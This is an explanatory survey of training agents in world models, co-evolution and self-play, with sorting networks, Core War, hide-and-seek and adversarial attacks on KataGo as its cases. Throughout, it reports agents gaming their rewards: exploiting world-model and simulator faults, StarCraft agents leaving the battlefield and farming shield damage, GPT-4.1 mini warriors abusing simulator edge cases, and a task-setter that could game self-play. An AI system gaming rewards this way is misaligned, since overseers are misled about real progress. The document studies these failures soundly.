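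Robots today train in successors to the simulators used for the Doom player and the robot hand. Current world models for robots often generate video. Given a camera image and a planned movement, the network produces the frames that should follow, and a reward model may check whether they show success. The controller usually learns first by imitating human demonstrations, then improves through reinforcement learning inside the world model.

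This can work well on real machines. *World4RL* (2025) describes a robot arm that learned six tasks from 150 recorded attempts at each: 50 by people, 50 by a partly trained controller and 50 by a controller that moved at random. After practising in the world model, with no further real trials, the arm succeeded 93.3% of the time. Each task began from the same arrangement of objects, so this result is little evidence of how the arm would handle a new arrangement. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

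*HaWMPO* (2026) warns that controllers can still learn to exploit a world model's errors, which researchers call hallucinations. It adds another network that scores how hallucinated each generated sequence is, so that reinforcement learning can take the score into account.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measures one such error. World models watched over the movements of four robot controllers and had to predict how often each would succeed. The comparison models' predictions roughly followed the line

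predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

so a controller that never succeeded would appear to succeed almost 9% of the time. The models tended to show a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. An improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The actual success rates came from a conventional simulator, so the test doesn't show how well either model matches the real world. It also used controllers that had not trained inside these models. Training there would reward a failed grasp whenever the video showed success, and would probably make such errors more frequent.

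Two other projects give an idea of how much correction helps on a real robot. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares the WorldSync model with one trained on expert demonstrations, using the same starting controller and the same amount of real interaction. After rounds of interaction and retraining, robots that had used WorldSync succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often on four tasks. Each result comes from 25 trials, so the smallest gap is a difference of three successes.

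*GroundedDream* (2026) trained a world model on 80 recordings of a real two-armed robot. Practice inside the model raised the robot's success rate by 8 percentage points. When the researchers first corrected how the model predicted motion, practice raised it by 20 percentage points. The 12-point difference estimates how much the model's errors had limited the improvement, but it doesn't separate the effect of the robot learning to exploit those errors from the effect of it practicing on inaccurate motion.

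Even the uncorrected model helped, whereas the Doom controllers trained at low temperatures did worse than random. This is probably partly because today's controllers start from human demonstrations and so spend more of their training in situations covered by the world model's training data.

### Fresh data from the places an agent visits

A world model learns from recordings of past behaviour. As an agent improves, it behaves differently and reaches situations missing from those recordings, where the model can only extrapolate. Some of the model's predictions will be too favourable, and an optimiser selects for the actions that lead to those predictions.

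Suppose 1,000 behaviours are all equally good in reality, and the world model's score for each is off by a random error, typically 10 points. The behaviour with the highest score will on average look about 32 points better than it is. With a million behaviours to choose from, the figure rises to about 49, because the wider search finds a larger error even though the model is no less accurate. Testing that behaviour in reality reveals the error, and retraining the model on the result removes it, but the search may then find another elsewhere.

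This is why many old recordings can't replace new ones. Ha and Schmidhuber needed only one round of data because a player moving at random saw enough of their simple scenario. For harder tasks, they proposed a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, the model learns from the new recordings, and the agent trains again in the improved model. They also suggested rewarding the agent for going where the model predicts badly. Mouret and colleagues likewise ran their real trials on members of the current population, because evolution was heading there.

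Domain randomisation can work without real data during training if reality lies within the range of its simulations, but only a real trial can confirm that it does. The agent trained with hand-set ranges looked excellent in OpenAI's simulator.

None of these methods requires the simulator to be as capable as the agent. Whenever the robot tries something, the real outcome shows what the simulator should have predicted, and the simulator only has to be corrected in the situations the agent encounters. But collecting these outcomes is slow and sometimes dangerous. For example, a rover whose model is unreliable near cliffs would have to drive near cliffs to collect the data needed to improve it.

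## Sorting networks evolved against evolving tests

Trials on a real robot can reveal errors in its simulator, but each one takes time. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis found a way to keep correcting a test entirely on a computer. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), he describes evolving procedures for sorting lists while a population of test lists evolved to make them fail.

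### How a sorting network works

A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons. Each comparison looks at two positions in a list and swaps the numbers there if the larger one comes first. The same comparisons happen in the same order whatever the numbers are. Five are enough to sort any four numbers, as in this example, which starts from 4, 2, 3, 1:

| Positions compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|
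| 1 and 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Engineers want networks with few comparisons, for use in sorting programs and switching circuits. They also need to know that a network always works, but 16 different numbers can come in about 21 trillion orders. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list at all, so it's enough to check those. To see why, suppose a network leaves a 9 ahead of a 5. Replace every number above 5 with a 1 and all the others with a 0. The network moves the new list's values in the same way, so it leaves a 1 ahead of a 0. Any faulty network therefore fails on at least one list of 0s and 1s. It might fail on only one, so a full check of a 16-input network runs through all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 of them.

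### Letting the tests evolve

In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that sorted 16 inputs with 65 comparisons, and conjectured that this was the minimum. By 1969 others had reduced the number to 60.

Hillis tried to evolve a network on a computer with 65,536 processors. His population had 65,536 networks, each with 60 to 120 comparisons, spread over a grid so that they mated with their neighbours. The program scored each network by the share of randomly sampled lists it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population reproduced. The best network he got this way had 65 comparisons.

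Hillis saw two reasons for the disappointing result. The population settled on a reasonable design that was hard to improve without first making it worse. The tests also became too easy. After a few generations nearly every network sorted most of the lists, so the scores hardly distinguished good networks from mediocre ones.

The four-input network shows that an easy test can mislead. Without its last comparison, it still sorts 12 of the 16 lists of 0s and 1s, but fails on 16 of the 24 possible orders of four different numbers. On ten random lists of 0s and 1s, it would typically get only two or three wrong. If all ten came from the four lists it can't sort (0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010), it would fail them all.

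Evolution can find such lists. Hillis added a second population of what he called parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 test lists. Each parasite tested the network at the same place on the grid and was scored by how many of its lists the network failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, parasites that exposed the flaw scored well and multiplied, so the design lost its advantage. Populations with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but Hillis saw no such tendency with evolving tests, even after tens of thousands of generations.

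| Network for 16 inputs | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 (best known in 1990) | 60 |
| Evolved by Hillis with random tests | 65 |
| Evolved by Hillis with evolving tests | 61 |

The 61-comparison network was an achievement, and it sorts any list of 16 numbers on any machine. But Hillis had given evolution a good start by supplying the first 32 comparisons, which most of the best human designs shared. He doesn't say how many runs he made. He also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but he reports only the evolving version in detail, because it gave the most interesting results. Some of the gain may have come from varying the tests rather than evolving them. Evolving tests also saved computing time, since each network needed only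 a few, so he could run more generations.

The tests were much simpler than the networks. Hillis stored the instructions for each network as 960 bits, while a test made of twenty lists of sixteen 0s and 1s takes up only 320. A list can't sort anything, and the program that scores the result only has to check whether the numbers are in order. This counts against the idea that an environment must be as complex as the agents in it. But the tests evolved by the same procedure as the networks and at a comparable rate, so the search for weaknesses was roughly as strong as the search for good networks. If "capable" refers to that search, Hillis's environment was about as capable as its agents.

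### Going round in circles

Co-evolution doesn't always work so well. Suppose a population plays rock-paper-scissors and nearly everyone plays rock. A mutant that plays paper wins almost every game, so paper takes over. Then scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each new strategy beats the one before it, but after three changes the population is back where it began.

Something similar can happen to sorting networks. Once the networks have fixed a weakness, the lists that exposed it stop scoring and die out. A mutation that brings the weakness back then doesn't lower a network's score until those lists evolve again.

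*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on the failures of co-evolution, gives examples of such cycles in nature. One is in side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak matings with females in the large territories of orange-throated ones. Over six years, biologists watched each type rise and fall in frequency in turn.

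Cycles get in the way of steady improvement, but *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) notes that they can preserve variety by stopping a single strategy from taking over too early.

### When one side always wins

Selection needs differences in score, and these disappear if every member of one population beats every member of the other. Researchers call this disengagement. In a simple game that shows the problem, each player is a string of 100 bits, all zeros at the start, and the string with more ones wins each contest. Suppose the best player on the weaker side has 55 ones and the worst on the stronger side has 60. Every player on the weaker side then scores zero, whether it has 55 ones or 20. Selection can no longer favor the better one, so further change depends on random mutations.

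Cartlidge ran this game with two populations of 25. In the population he called hosts, a mutated bit was equally likely to become 0 or 1. In the other, the parasites, it became 1 three times out of four. In a typical run both sides improved at first, but the parasites pulled ahead and the two populations lost contact. Both then got worse, drifting back towards the number of ones that mutation alone would produce, which was 50 for the hosts and 75 for the parasites. When he raised the parasites' bias to nine in ten, the populations lost contact within 50 generations and never regained it.

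Real problems often favour one side too. A random sorting network sorts very badly, so even a random list is hard for it, and the tests begin with an advantage.

### Comfortable stalemates

Both sides can also stop improving while their scores still look good. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called this a mediocre stable state in 1998, and *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) still describes it as one of the main obstacles to an arms race that keeps producing new strategies.

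Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess players that take turns to play white. If everyone deliberately loses when playing black, everyone wins half their games. They would also win half their games if both sides played as well as possible, so the scores can't distinguish the two cases. Selection can produce this arrangement without any communication between the players.

In another example, one population produces coin tosses and the other predicts them. Ideally, the tosses are random and each predictor guesses heads and tails equally often. But if half of the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails, they are wrong half the time on average, whatever the tosses are. The producers therefore gain nothing by being unpredictable, even though each predictor would always be wrong against a coin that only landed on the other side.

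### Why a rising score can mean nothing

In ordinary evolution, a higher score usually means a better solution, as long as the score measures the right thing. In co-evolution, a score also depends on the opponents, which are changing too. Suppose in the bit-string game the players on both sides have about 70 ones and win half their contests. Later, one side falls to 60 ones and the other to 50. The first side now wins nearly every contest, so its score has nearly doubled even though its players are worse. If both sides instead improve at the same rate, their scores stay flat.

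The only way to know whether the networks are improving is to measure them against a fixed standard. According to Cartlidge, Hillis did this by testing the best network of each generation on every possible list of 0s and 1s. Few problems allow such a complete check. Backgammon researchers have instead used a fixed computer opponent, which works only while strong players still score better against it than weak ones do.

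Another method is to play each generation's champion against all the earlier champions. If the population is improving steadily, the newest champion should beat them all. If the population is cycling, it will beat some generations and lose to others in a repeating pattern. This can detect a cycle without an outside standard, but it can't show that the players would do well against opponents they didn't evolve against.

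### Keeping old opponents

In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, Rosin and Belew (1997) proposed countering forgetting with a "hall of fame" that saves the best individual from every generation. New individuals compete against a sample of these old opponents as well as against current ones.

In rock-paper-scissors, each move gets one win, one draw and one loss against an archive of all three, so switching moves no longer raises a player's score. In a richer game, some strategy might beat two or more of the old champions, and testing against the archive would favour that strategy over repeating the cycle.

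Rosin and Belew tested the idea on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses. They also proposed dividing the points for beating an opponent among all the players that beat it, so that beating an opponent few others can beat earns more. This protects unusual skills that would be lost if players were scored only by their number of wins. Cartlidge reports that the hall of fame has improved results in several kinds of problem.

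But a large archive can keep the test nearly the same from one generation to the next. If 25 current opponents and 1,000 old champions all count equally, the current opponents make up only about 2% of the test. The population can then get stuck, as it would in ordinary evolution. Archives were also designed to prevent forgetting, and they may do little for a population that loses every contest. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that few existing remedies dealt with disengagement.

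### Making the tests less severe

Cartlidge and Seth Bullock's own remedy was to stop rewarding tests for being as hard as possible. They took the idea from diseases like the common cold, which spreads through contact between people and so benefits from leaving its host well enough to go out.

Let x be a parasite's number of wins divided by the number won by the best parasite of its generation. Cartlidge sets the parasite's fitness to

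f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where λ is a number between 0.5 and 1 that the designer chooses. Fitness is highest when x equals λ. If λ is 1, winning more is always better. If λ is 0.75, the best parasite of the generation gets a fitness of only 0.89, while one with three quarters as many wins gets 1. With λ at 0.5, the parasite with the most wins gets nothing.

In the bit-string game, a λ of 0.75 kept the two populations in contact for the whole run, even when nine in ten of the parasites' mutations produced a 1. Both sides also reached more 1s than when parasites were rewarded for winning as often as possible. But the formula has to be in place before the populations lose contact. When Cartlidge introduced it afterwards, it made no difference, because every parasite was winning every contest and they all still had equal fitness. If the tests are too mild, the populations stay in contact but stop short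 of the best solutions.

The evidence from sorting networks is less clear. In *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), Cartlidge and Bullock evolved networks of 45 comparisons for 13 inputs, with 30 runs per condition. Milder tests helped considerably in populations of 25, but the advantage shrank in populations of 50 and 100. This fits their explanation, since one side is less likely to win every contest in a larger population. They call the results suggestive but not conclusive, because the evolution of sorting networks is complex and hard to analyse.

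This complicates the argument that an environment must be at least as capable as its agents. A test that is too hard can be as useless for teaching as one that is too easy, because if no agent can pass it, selection has no basis for favoring one agent over another. A check for exploits is different because it can block every exploit without harming learning, as long as agents can still earn points honestly.

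### Programs that fight for a computer's memory

Researchers have since applied co-evolution beyond sorting. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolved obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that crossed them. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents that train against changing opponents, tasks or checks on their work.

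In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns carrying out one instruction each. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including another warrior's code. If a warrior executes the wrong kind of instruction, that part of it stops. The last warrior running wins. Some warriors scatter these fatal instructions through the memory, some copy themselves as fast as possible, and others search for their opponents before attacking.

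The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified old ones. The simulator ran each battle 20 times from random starting positions. When two warriors both survive to the end of a battle, each scores 1. If one dies a quarter of the way through, it scores 0.25 and the survivor scores 1.75. To keep a variety of strategies, the program grouped warriors by how much memory they used and how many threads (separate lines of execution) they started during a battle, and kept the best of each type. When Kumar and colleagues removed this feature, the search produced weaker warriors.

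They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Of these human programs, 96% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior could beat or draw with only 28% of them. Each had learned to defeat its own training opponent and not much else, as a network might learn to sort only the lists in its test.

They then made 96 longer runs, each starting from a single human program. In every round, the model evolved a new warrior to defeat the champions of earlier rounds, which stayed unchanged. Some runs used only the latest champion, and others used up to ten. To measure progress, they tested the champions against 317 human programs. None of these had been used to score the evolving warriors, except any that had served as a starting opponent.

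On average, later champions beat or drew with more of the human programs than earlier ones did, whatever the length of the history, so even facing only the previous champion produced some general skill. A longer history mainly reduced the number of circles, groups of three champions in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer of them with a history of ten than with a history of one. One of the strongest warriors, which they chose as an example, beat 80% of the human programs and drew with another 4%.

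Champions from different runs also came to perform more alike against the human programs, though their code remained just as varied. The effect was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. The effect suggests that some ways of playing Core War are generally good and that competition tends to lead to them, whatever the starting point.

These results are better evidence of progress than rising scores would be, because the human programs didn't change. But they come from one game on an imaginary computer, and the warriors can't run anywhere else. The opponents also didn't fully co-evolve, because the old champions could never respond to the new ones.

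Kumar and colleagues also report in an appendix that the language model's warriors exploited edge cases in the simulator, such as numbers that grew exponentially to astronomical size. The researchers had to add code to handle these cases. Competition between the warriors could not have fixed the simulator, because it rewards a warrior for beating its opponents, whether it wins by good play or by exploiting a fault.

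## Self-play in hide-and-seek and in Go

The Core War programs exploited faults in an imaginary computer with a short list of instructions. A physics simulator has many more faults to exploit, while the rules of a board game can be programmed exactly. Researchers have trained agents in both kinds of world by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, so the games stay at about the right difficulty.

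### Six strategies in one playground

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

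A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers' score was the reverse. Agents got no points for touching a box or a ramp.

| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
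| Seekers push a ramp against the fort and jump in | about 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before they hide | about 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the final one because the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

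This looks like good evidence for Christiano's view that complexity comes mostly from opponents, but the surroundings mattered too. When the researchers removed the walls, only four of the six strategies appeared. With no walls and only one agent on each side, the agents learned at most two, and the hiders merely carried boxes as shields. The agents still competed in these simpler worlds, but they had less to compete with. Baker and colleagues also concede that even the full arena probably has no seventh strategy.

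### How to surf on a box

The seekers' fifth strategy, which the researchers called box surfing, would not work in a real playground. A person walks by pushing backwards on the ground, which pushes them forwards. Someone standing on a box can only push on the box. If they hold on to it and try to walk, their feet push it backwards just as hard as their grip pulls it forwards, so they might jerk it about but could not ride it across the playground.

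The simulated agents had no feet. To move, an agent applied a force directly to its own body, and the program allowed this whether or not the agent was touching the ground. Grabbing a box fastened the agent to it. If the agent has mass m, the box has mass M and the force is F, then without friction the two move off together with acceleration

a = F / (m + M)

In reality F would be zero, because nothing outside the agent and the box pushes them along. A seeker got onto the box by dragging it next to a locked ramp and climbing the ramp. The hiders had locked the ramps so that nobody could move them, but seekers could still climb them.

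Box surfing is more accurately blamed on how the hide-and-seek researchers let agents move than on the physics simulator. Dharna and colleagues call it a simulator bug, but the simulator, a widely used program called MuJoCo, correctly calculated the effect of the force that moved the agents. No real agent could produce that force.

Other exploits did come from the engine. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The technology site Packt Hub lists another from OpenAI's announcement, in which seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

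An early version of the arena had no boundary. Hiders learned to pick up a wall or a box, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run away forever. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders then always won, but according to OpenAI captions reproduced by Packt Hub, hiders learned this only in rare cases. Both could be true if hiders discovered the trick in few training runs but always won once they had.

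The researchers fixed this one by hand, adding walls around the arena and a 10-point penalty for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applied at every step, as the other rewards did, a hider that ran away unseen would lose 9 points a step instead of gaining 1. In a simpler version of the arena, they also penalised agents for taking objects outside, which would discourage hiders from getting rid of a ramp.

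The researchers did not have to repair box surfing, because the hiders learned to counter it by locking every box. But this took time, and teams of one or two hiders often ran out of it, so the hiders' average score kept falling even after they had learned the defence. The seekers could still have surfed on any box left unlocked. Competition can make an exploit less useful if the other side can counter it. Seekers could not counter a hider who had a head start and unlimited room, so in that case the researchers had to intervene.

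Competition also doesn't stop agents from exploiting the rules in ways the researchers dislike. In another version of the game, hiders had to protect food scattered around the arena. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes. This solved the problem very well without breaking any physical law, but it wasn't the construction skill the researchers had been trying to produce.

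### Soldiers that left the battlefield

The StarCraft II agents that got the game's built-in player to fight for them had also exploited an unguarded edge, by walking off the battlefield. Each agent controlled one soldier, and leaving was much easier than winning a battle, which required precise control and coordination with the other agents. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were rising and the team thought training was going as planned. They discovered what was happening only when they looked at the agents' behavior.

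In the same project, agents learned to exploit the scoring instead of finishing off their enemies. They earned points for damaging enemies, but one of StarCraft's armies has shields that recover over time. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it earns 150 points once. An agent that wears down the shield, waits for it to recover and attacks again earns another 50 points each time, for as long as the battle lasts.

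Neither exploit needed a learning opponent, but self-play keeps giving agents new reasons to look for faults. Box surfing was of little use to seekers until the hiders began locking the ramps away, and it appeared about 270 million games later.

### Whether the skills were useful elsewhere

Baker and colleagues tested whether the fort-building agents had learned something general about objects or only how to win one game. They gave the trained network five new tasks and compared it with a network that started from scratch and one that had already been trained with rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

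| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | slightly better than both others |
| Lock four boxes in an order it must discover | slightly better than both others |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both others |
| Remember how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | slightly worse than the network trained to explore |
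| Build a shelter around a cylinder | no better in the end than starting from scratch, and slower to learn |

The last result is surprising because the hiders were best at building shelters. OpenAI acknowledges that the network could clearly move objects precisely during hide-and-seek but could not use that skill in another setting without much more training. The network's ability to find its way back improved over the course of the game, but on the two building tasks, a copy from the first stage, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as copies from later stages.

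All five tasks used the same simulator and kinds of object as hide-and-seek, which favored the agents. Most of the comparisons rest on only three training runs each. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to make them able to handle situations they have never met, and these results suggest that the agents were fitted to a niche.

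### A game with exact rules

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A program can enforce these rules completely. It doesn't have to simulate any physical forces, so a move that is good on a computer is also good on a physical board.

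The skills that programs learn in Go are useful outside the computer. Dharna and colleagues quote an example from David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go programs. Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner openings that players had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some in favour of its own, which top players now study.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. The unit of search is the visit, roughly one look at a possible future position. KataGo needs about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

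Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried to train an opponent to beat KataGo without being good at Go. Their attacker started from a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first played early, weaker versions of KataGo, because a random player would lose every game against the latest one, and moved on to stronger versions as it improved.

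The first attacker trained for 20 processor-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It secured a small corner and left a few hopeless stones scattered in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and ignore them. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the attacker passed too, ending the game. But KataGo lost because, under the computer Go rules it had trained on, an empty area that touches both players' stones counts for neither.

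Wang and colleagues fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass when passing might still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games, and the rule barely changed KataGo's strength in ordinary play.

They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of what KataGo's own training took, and it found a different weakness. The attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. It often detects the danger only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring, too late to save it.

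The attacker won 95.7% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which would take a good home computer over an hour a move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle like the one that rock-paper-scissors players go through in co-evolution.

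People can use the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against several other superhuman programs. The attack exploits a flaw in KataGo itself, so it works wherever KataGo plays, whereas box surfing works only in OpenAI's simulated environment.

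### Trying to close the hole

KataGo's developers began to train it on the weakness before Wang and colleagues had finished their work. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original attacker won less and less often, and eventually lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits a move. But after another 1,155 processor-days of training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that version playing at 4,096 visits a move.

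David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave one reason for this on a Go forum, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. The program had learned to recognise danger mainly when the capture was only a few moves away. An attacker could still win by making the ring impossible to save much earlier than that. Each new version of the network would learn to recognise the danger a little further ahead, so the repair had to proceed backwards from the end of the game.

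In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after KataGo had practised for longer, and also tested two others. They trained new attackers against each defence, because a defence that stops only old attacks is of little use against someone still looking for new ones.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
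| KataGo, December 2023, "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped the December 2023 version. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But the "gift" attack was new. KataGo lets the attacker capture two of its stones and needs to capture one in return, but doing so would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a map of the moves it forbids. The attacker that found this mistake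 used only 6% as much computing as KataGo.

The nine-round defence was a deliberate arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained until it could beat the new KataGo or reached a computing limit. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to avoid forgetting ordinary Go. With a modest amount of search, each new version beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones, so forgetting, the usual cause of cycles in co-evolution, was not the problem. The final version still lost to new variations on the ring, which looked nearly the same to a human as the old ones and were no harder for a human to defend against.

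Even so, the arms race made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker won most of its games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing, but it won only 4% at 4,096 visits and stopped improving. The original attacker had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits against the undefended KataGo. The slow arrival of new attacks also limited the defence, since training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

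Another possible cause was the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes a board in small overlapping patches, so information about one side of a large ring takes many steps to reach the other. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge locally whether stones were safe, which would fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate any two parts of the board directly. Their program reached the level of top human players, but an attacker retrained against it won 78% of games. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

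This rules out convolution as the only cause, though Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. According to KataGo's training site, a version released in July 2026 was the first official one to support transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks, and its self-play will switch to them too. Their strength in ordinary games is little evidence that they handle rings well, as the earlier KataGo showed.

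A match that same month suggests how much stronger KataGo is than humans when nobody uses a trick. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), but he received a two-stone handicap and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap at about 17 points and describes how Shin kept the position simple in the second game to protect that lead. Shin needed two extra stones to win by ordinary means, whereas Pelrine, using the ring attack, could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and still win.

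### Why self-play missed what a weak player found

In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends with a player that no opponent can exploit. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) similarly expects that, in practice, enough self-play in Go and chess will explore the rules well enough for superhuman play. KataGo is superhuman, but its self-play left part of the game almost unexplored. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing against an equal that judges positions the same way discourages exploration. If neither copy sees that a ring of stones is in danger, neither has a reason to attack one, so neither loses the games that would teach it to defend.

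The paper on software agents raises more concern about games in which one program sets tasks and another solves them. The task-setter earns most when the solver rarely succeeds, but is penalised if the solver never does. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a task. If it succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in about two cases out of three, so the task-setter should aim for a somewhat higher rate. It could get a 20% rate by asking the solver to guess a random number from one to five. The task-setter would then earn a good reward indefinitely while the solver learned nothing. The paper argues that a clever enough task-setter has strategies with this effect, and recommends tying the tasks closely to real material and limiting self-play. In Go, the rules at least prevent a player from winning by making the game pointless.

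The attack on KataGo counts against the claim that a tester must be as capable as the agent it tests. The attacker was far worse at Go and had a fraction of the training, yet it found a weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited in years of public use. It did have other advantages, since KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker learned, and the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker also needed to find only one weakness anywhere in KataGo's play. A tester that can play a frozen copy of an agent any number of times may not need to be nearly as skilled as the agent.

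The weakness was harder to fix than to find. The rule against passing too early stopped the first attack completely, because that attack depended on an early pass. The ring attack uses only ordinary moves, and whether a ring is in danger depends on the stones around it, so the developers tried to teach KataGo the defence through examples. KataGo learned the examples, but new attackers beat it with slightly different rings.

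## Training environments generated to find an agent's weaknesses

A program that searched for situations KataGo handled badly, and made it practise them, might have exposed its weakness to ring attacks during training. Researchers have built such programs, mostly for mazes, obstacle courses and small games, and call the approach unsupervised environment design. A person writes an environment but leaves some features open, such as where the walls go, and a program sets them to target the agent's current weaknesses. Hillis's lists evolved to expose faults in sorting networks in a similar way, but here each test is a small world instead of a list.

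### Obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

In POET, the obstacle-course program that Wang and colleagues built at Uber, a neural network controls the four joints of a two-legged walker. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

A run begins with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

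1. **Mutate.** If a walker scores 200 or more on its own course, the program can copy the course with random changes, such as wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground.
2. **Filter.** The program runs a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. **Train.** Every walker practises on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** From time to time, the program tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

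The program keeps up to 20 courses and drops the oldest to make room.

Transfers between courses helped in ways that would have been hard to plan. On one flat course, a walker learned to shuffle without standing up. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. The program then tried this walker on the flat course, where it replaced the shuffler and went on to score 349. Without the transfer, the shuffler reached 309 with the same amount of training.

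Wang and colleagues tested whether the gradual build-up mattered by training new walkers directly on each of five courses that POET had created and solved.

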